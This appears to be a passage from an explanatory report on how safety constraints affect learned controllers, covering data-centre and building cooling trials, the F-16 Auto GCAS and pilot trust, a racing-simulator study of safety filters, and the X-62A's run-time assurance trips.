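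The developers limited the system to a narrower operating range than the plant allowed, accepting that this would reduce the energy savings. Even so, energy use per unit of cooling was 12% below the historical baseline at launch and about 30% below it nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to more data. The developers planned to widen the limits later to save more energy.

The 30% figure shows that a tightly constrained controller can still do far better than the one it replaces. Google did not report a comparison with a wider range, so it is unclear how much the narrow one limited the improvement. The baseline was the plant's own past performance, so other changes over those months could also have contributed.

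### Trials in commercial buildings

DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane later ran a more careful comparison at two sites, a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. For three months, they alternated daily between the learning controller and Trane's rule-based one (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*). They discarded the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The learning controller used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Trane had tuned its controller before the trial, so the savings over an ordinary plant might have been larger.

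The learning controller had to obey 59 limits on its actions and 24 on measurements such as temperature. It could guarantee that its actions stayed within their limits, but it had to predict whether the measurements would. Several networks predicted each measurement, and the controller added a margin in proportion to their disagreement. As in the furnace example, the margin shrank when the spread was smaller.

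Luo and colleagues considered penalties instead, because small violations of the measurement limits were acceptable. They found it very hard to get suitable penalty values from the building managers. In practice, the learning controller met these limits about as often as Trane's controller did.

Writing the limits down was also difficult. The managers could recognise an unacceptable situation but had never had to list every rule in mathematical form. Some of the first limits conflicted and left the controller with no permitted action. Others ruled out actions that Trane's controller was taking and the learning controller would also have chosen. The team worked with Trane to relax those limits. This is direct evidence that badly specified limits blocked useful actions, but the researchers could not measure how much energy relaxing them saved.

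The savings were smaller in hot weather and at high demand. Luo and colleagues suggest that the equipment was running near its maximum capacity at those times, which left the controller fewer choices. That capacity is a physical limit, so removing the safety constraints would not have restored the lost savings.

These results are now several years old. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still uses the two building trials as its example of learned control in commercial cooling, and describes them as field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. It does not count Google's data centres as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning, because Google's public descriptions could also fit a controller that predicts energy use and picks the best action. This matters little for judging how much constraints reduce performance, since both kinds of controller can choose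 only actions that the limits allow.

### The missing unconstrained twin

Studies in all three fields usually compare one constrained system with another. Human drivers are subject to traffic laws, the robot cells already had safety zones, and Trane's controller had its own operating rules. A result such as "9% more productive" or "13% less energy" therefore measures the gain from a better controller or better-chosen limits. Without limits, the same machine might have performed even better, or it might have hit someone or damaged the equipment.

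Operators have good reasons not to test a system with its safety constraints removed. A factory can't remove a robot's protective stop for a month to see how much faster it works, and an experiment with cars that ignored following distances would put other road users at risk. Simulations can compare the constrained and unconstrained versions, but they need a realistic model of how people behave around the machine.

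Some of the reported gains came from replacing cautious assumptions with measurements rather than from accepting more danger, so they are evidence against outdated or overly strict limits more than against limits in general.

Operators could still estimate how much a limit reduces performance by varying it within a range they already consider safe. A cooling plant could alternate between two temperature limits on different days, using the same controller and the same corrections for weather and demand as in the building trials. The difference in energy use would show how much the limit matters over that range. A factory could alternate between two approved zones and also observe whether workers change their routes when the zone changes, which can't be learned from replayed recordings. For cars, the test would have to cover whole stretches of road, because a longer gap in front of one car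 can delay many others behind it.

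## Do constraints make people trust and use the system?

A safety filter's effect on performance also depends on how the people who work with it respond. They may switch it off if it annoys them, or take risks they used to avoid if they rely on it too much.

People's *reported trust* in a system, which is what they say in a questionnaire or interview, can differ from their *reliance* on it, which is what they do, such as leaving it on. Trust is *warranted* if the system works well enough to deserve it. *Safety with Agency* (Lidard et al., 2025) mentions lane-keeping systems that stop cars from drifting out of their lanes but can make them bounce from one lane marking to the other. Some drivers lose confidence in these systems and disable them.

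The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), the backup-based filter mentioned earlier, is a good test case because it takes control from expert pilots who are free to switch it off. It has also been in service since 2014, so its record includes years of use outside the laboratory.

### How the F-16's system chooses its moment

Auto GCAS exists to prevent *controlled flight into terrain*, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may be unconscious, disoriented or concentrating on something else. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

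The system continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map, as Thuloweit explains in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*. When the predicted path touches the terrain profile, an autopilot takes over, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity (5 G). Once the aircraft is clear of the ground, the autopilot returns control to the pilot.

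An F-16 diving at 45 degrees and 200 m/s loses 141 m of height every second. If rolling upright takes one second, the aircraft loses 141 m during the roll and about 290 m more during the pull-up, so the recovery has to start at least 430 m above flat ground. Starting at 1,000 m would leave a much larger safety margin, but it would also interrupt many dives that the pilot had under control.

The developers ranked their requirements, according to Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*:

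1. Do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft.
2. Do not impede the mission.
3. Avoid collisions with the ground.

The developers put the system's purpose last because earlier systems that only warned the pilot had been prone to false alarms, which reduce trust, and pilots could switch Auto GCAS off if it got in their way. They therefore treated an unwanted recovery as a design failure, not as harmless extra caution.

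Arithmetic supports this order. Suppose one version of the system prevents 98% of these crashes and pilots always leave it on. A more cautious version prevents 99.5% when it is on, but it interrupts pilots so often that they switch it off on a tenth of their flights. If all flights are equally dangerous, the cautious version prevents just under 90% of these crashes. The real figure would probably be lower, because pilots are most likely to switch the system off for low flying, when they need it most.

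### A budget for unwanted recoveries

To find out when pilots consider a recovery a nuisance, the developers had them fly towards terrain in various conditions and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The pilots also rated their anxiety at that moment, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. Earlier efforts had defined a nuisance by height above the ground, but the developers used the time left before impact.

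Lyons and colleagues use the term *nuisance budget* for the time between the earliest recovery that pilots would accept and the latest one that would still clear the ground. If the budget were two seconds, the system could take over from the 45-degree dive anywhere between about 710 m and 430 m.

The budget limits how large a safety margin the designers can use. If the terrain map might be wrong by 50 m, allowing for that error uses about 0.35 seconds in the 45-degree dive. In a 10-degree dive, the aircraft descends at only 35 m/s, so the same allowance uses 1.4 seconds. Better maps and predictions therefore make the system more acceptable to pilots as well as safer.

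### What pilots said

Pilots at first resisted Auto GCAS, even though it could save lives. *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides published by ASASI, a society of air safety investigators, describes their resistance as "fierce."

Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base. The pilots' trust depended most on the system's ability to avoid false alarms, and they became much more accepting once they no longer feared interference. They also valued the system's reliability, which they had seen in tests.

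Two other features helped. The recovery feels familiar because it resembles the one pilots learn in training. The display also shows two arrowheads that move toward each other as a recovery approaches, so the takeover doesn't surprise the pilot.

These findings are based on what test pilots said in interviews, and test pilots know the system far better than most of its users. The research team also included staff from organisations that had helped to develop or test the system, which may have discouraged criticism. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) extended the research to pilots in ordinary F-16 units, again using interviews. According to slides from a National Academies presentation, the whole research programme, which ran from 2015 to 2018, sampled about 500 F-16 pilots.

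The 15 interviews provide evidence of pilots' attitudes but no record of how often they switch the system off. Interviewing more pilots would make the account of their attitudes more reliable, but it couldn't replace that record. The best evidence of reliance would be a record of the switch's position on every flight and the pilot's reason each time the system was turned off.

### Does the system deserve their trust?

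There is stronger evidence that trust in the system is warranted. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the system made about 1,600 automatic recoveries during one series of flight tests totaling 141 hours. If all of them had succeeded, that would suggest a failure rate below about 0.2% in those test conditions. The developers estimated that the system would have prevented up to 98% of past accidents of this type.

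Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, reports the highest count of aircraft and pilots saved in service, at 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Neither page is dated, so the counts may differ only because one page is more recent.

It is sometimes hard to tell whether the system or the pilot saved the aircraft. In the 2016 incident described earlier, the student woke up and pulled back on the stick after the system had already started its recovery. His instructor told Air Combat Command that he didn't know at first whether the student or the system had righted the jet. They later worked it out from the cockpit recording.

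The counts show that the system saves lives, but they also leave out crashes it failed to prevent and recoveries that pilots did not want. Even so, saving a dozen aircraft is a large benefit for a filter that does nothing on almost every flight.

Air forces continue to adopt such systems. The US Navy will install Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*. Taiwan plans to have it on all its F-16Vs before the end of 2028, according to Focus Taiwan's *F-16 collision avoidance system to go fully operational in 2028* (2026). In December 2026, Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported that Lockheed Martin would supply Israel with a system that can take control of an F-16 in an emergency. These purchases show that air forces rely on the technology, but their pilots may still switch it off.

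### Racing drivers with a safety filter

A study by Oh, Lidard and colleagues tested how people respond to a filter that intervenes much more often. The 83 participants, most of whom could drive but had never raced, used a realistic racing simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. They drove a powerful BMW around the Silverstone circuit and tried to overtake a slower car.

The researchers compared two filters that used the same neural network to estimate safety. The network estimated V(x), the smallest clearance the car would have from the track edge and the other car if it were driven as well as possible from state x. It also estimated Q(x, u), the same clearance if the car first took action u.

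- The *last-resort filter* left the driver alone until V reached zero, then took over completely.
- The *human-centred filter* chose an action close to the driver's own that satisfied Q(x, u) ≥ 0.7·V(x). If the car could still maintain a clearance of 1 m, the next action had to preserve at least 0.7 m. The filter checked this 30 times a second, so it usually started with small corrections.

Twenty-nine drivers were assigned to each filter, and another 25 drove without one. Everyone drove for five minutes without help, then ten minutes under their assigned condition, then five more minutes without help. Before the middle session, the researchers told all drivers that they might receive AI assistance, so they could check whether merely expecting help made people feel safer.

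The table compares the groups in the middle session. "No clear difference" means that the difference was not statistically significant.

| Measure | Type of evidence | Human-centred filter compared with no filter | Human-centred filter compared with last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the track | Driving data | Less often | No clear difference |
| Collisions | Driving data | No clear difference | No clear difference |
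| Lap time | Driving data | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Sense of control | Questionnaire | No clear difference | Stronger |
| Smoothness of the drive | Questionnaire | No clear difference | Smoother |
| Satisfaction | Questionnaire | Higher | Higher |
| Trust in the assistant | Questionnaire | Higher | No clear difference |

The human-centred filter almost eliminated failures. Drivers using it were also the only group to average under three minutes on their final lap, although the differences in lap time could have been due to chance. A car that left the track or hit the other car had to restart from a standstill, so avoiding failures also shortened lap times. The lap times therefore don't show how the filter affects a driver who never crashes.

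Drivers with the last-resort filter felt less in control than they had in their first session, when they drove without help. The human-centred filter intervened during 30.3% of the driving time, compared with 19.7% for the last-resort filter, but it changed the driver's commands by about 40% less on average. Drivers apparently minded a few large takeovers more than many small corrections.

The unassisted drivers reported the strongest sense of control on average. Each group had fewer than 30 people, too few to reliably detect a modest loss of control, so the study does not rule out such a loss under the human-centred filter.

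Drivers also rated the last-resort filter as less predictable than the "assistance" in the unassisted group, even though that group had no assistance. This result is weak because answers to the two questions about predictability hardly agreed. The answers about control and smoothness were more consistent.

Drivers could not switch a filter off, so the study measured reported trust but not reliance. They also risked only a restart, so some might accept more or less interference in a real car.

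### Early corrections and late takeovers

Auto GCAS works much like the filter that the racing drivers liked less, waiting until the last moment and then taking over completely. But the test pilots approved of this and considered a recovery acceptable only if it was both late and forceful.

The most likely explanation is how often each filter acts. An experienced pilot can fly for years without triggering Auto GCAS, and a pilot who does trigger it may be unconscious. The inexperienced racing drivers were near the limit for much of every lap, so the last-resort filter repeatedly took control of the car. Pilots also know the recovery manoeuvre from training, whereas the racing filter handed control to a neural network that hadn't been trained to drive smoothly.

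A filter that takes over late therefore seems suitable when people rarely approach the limit, and one that corrects early and gently seems suitable when they work close to it. Nobody has tested this directly, but researchers could have beginners and experienced drivers try both filters on the same track and let them switch the filter off at any time.

### When people trust a filter too much

A pilot who believes that Auto GCAS will always pull up in time might fly lower or more aggressively. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots could use the arrowheads to judge how close they can get to the ground. The estimate that the system can prevent 98% of past accidents assumes that pilots fly as they did before.

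People would have to take many more risks to cancel the benefit of a filter this effective. If Auto GCAS prevents 98% of crashes, dangerous dives would have to become 50 times as common before as many pilots died as without it. If a filter prevents only half of crashes, dangerous situations would only have to double. But a pilot who has picked up riskier habits faces the full extra danger whenever the system is off or its map is wrong.

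The racing study found a possible sign of dependence. In the last session, when no one had a filter, the drivers who had never had one continued to improve, while both filtered groups slowed down. The filtered groups ended up slightly slower than the unassisted group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Lidard and colleagues suggest that the filtered groups had learned less because they relied on the filter, much as some learned controllers do. Ten minutes of assistance is too short to show how skills change over months.

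*GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents* (Walsh, 2026) reports that a US safety committee listed over-reliance on autopilots and declining manual flying skills among the factors in fatal crashes of small aircraft into terrain. This warning applies more directly to filters that correct people all the time than to Auto GCAS, which leaves the flying to pilots until the last moment and so still gives them plenty of practice.

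Flight recordings could show whether pilots take more risks with Auto GCAS. An air force could compare how low and how steeply the same pilots flew on similar training missions before and after it installed the system. That would be better evidence than the pilots' own accounts of whether they fly differently.

### Permission to fly a learned controller

Constraints can also make an organisation willing to let a machine operate at all. In late 2022, the US Air Force and the defence research agency DARPA let learned controllers fly the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues write in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) that proving an autonomous controller safe by ordinary testing might take hundreds of billions of hours. A single aircraft would need more than 11 million years to fly 100 billion hours.

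The X-62A already had a protection system from the 1990s. The Air Current reports that its "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. The limits also confine experiments to a smaller range of flight conditions than an F-16 can handle, which leaves the pilot room to recover.

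Engineers could therefore change the learned controllers without changing the protection. They altered more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base. The flights began with defensive manoeuvres and ended with mock dogfights against a human pilot in another F-16, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The test pilot school's chief test pilot told The Air Current that every flight had counted as "low risk", meaning no more dangerous than flying an ordinary F-16.

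This supports the earlier point that a limit can let a machine work where it otherwise could not. It is little evidence of how well the learned controllers flew, because a trip disconnects a controller without improving it. A bad controller could have been just as safe and spent most of its time disconnected. Trips per flight hour would be a better measure of control quality.

The tests also can't separate the effect of the trips from that of the safety pilot, who FlightGlobal notes is always aboard when the X-62A flies. A newer programme with six modified F-16s has the same limitation. Small Wars Journal's *The F-16 Flies With AI* (2026) describes a human pilot who commands the take-off and can override the software, an arrangement that keeps certification times short.

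Developers are now giving the software harder tasks. In April 2026, a learned controller on the X-62A used live infrared data to intercept another aircraft, DefenseScoop (2026) reports. A parallel programme tested stronger safety rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026). On an aircraft with nobody aboard, such rules would have to do more than disconnect the controller, because no safety pilot could take over.
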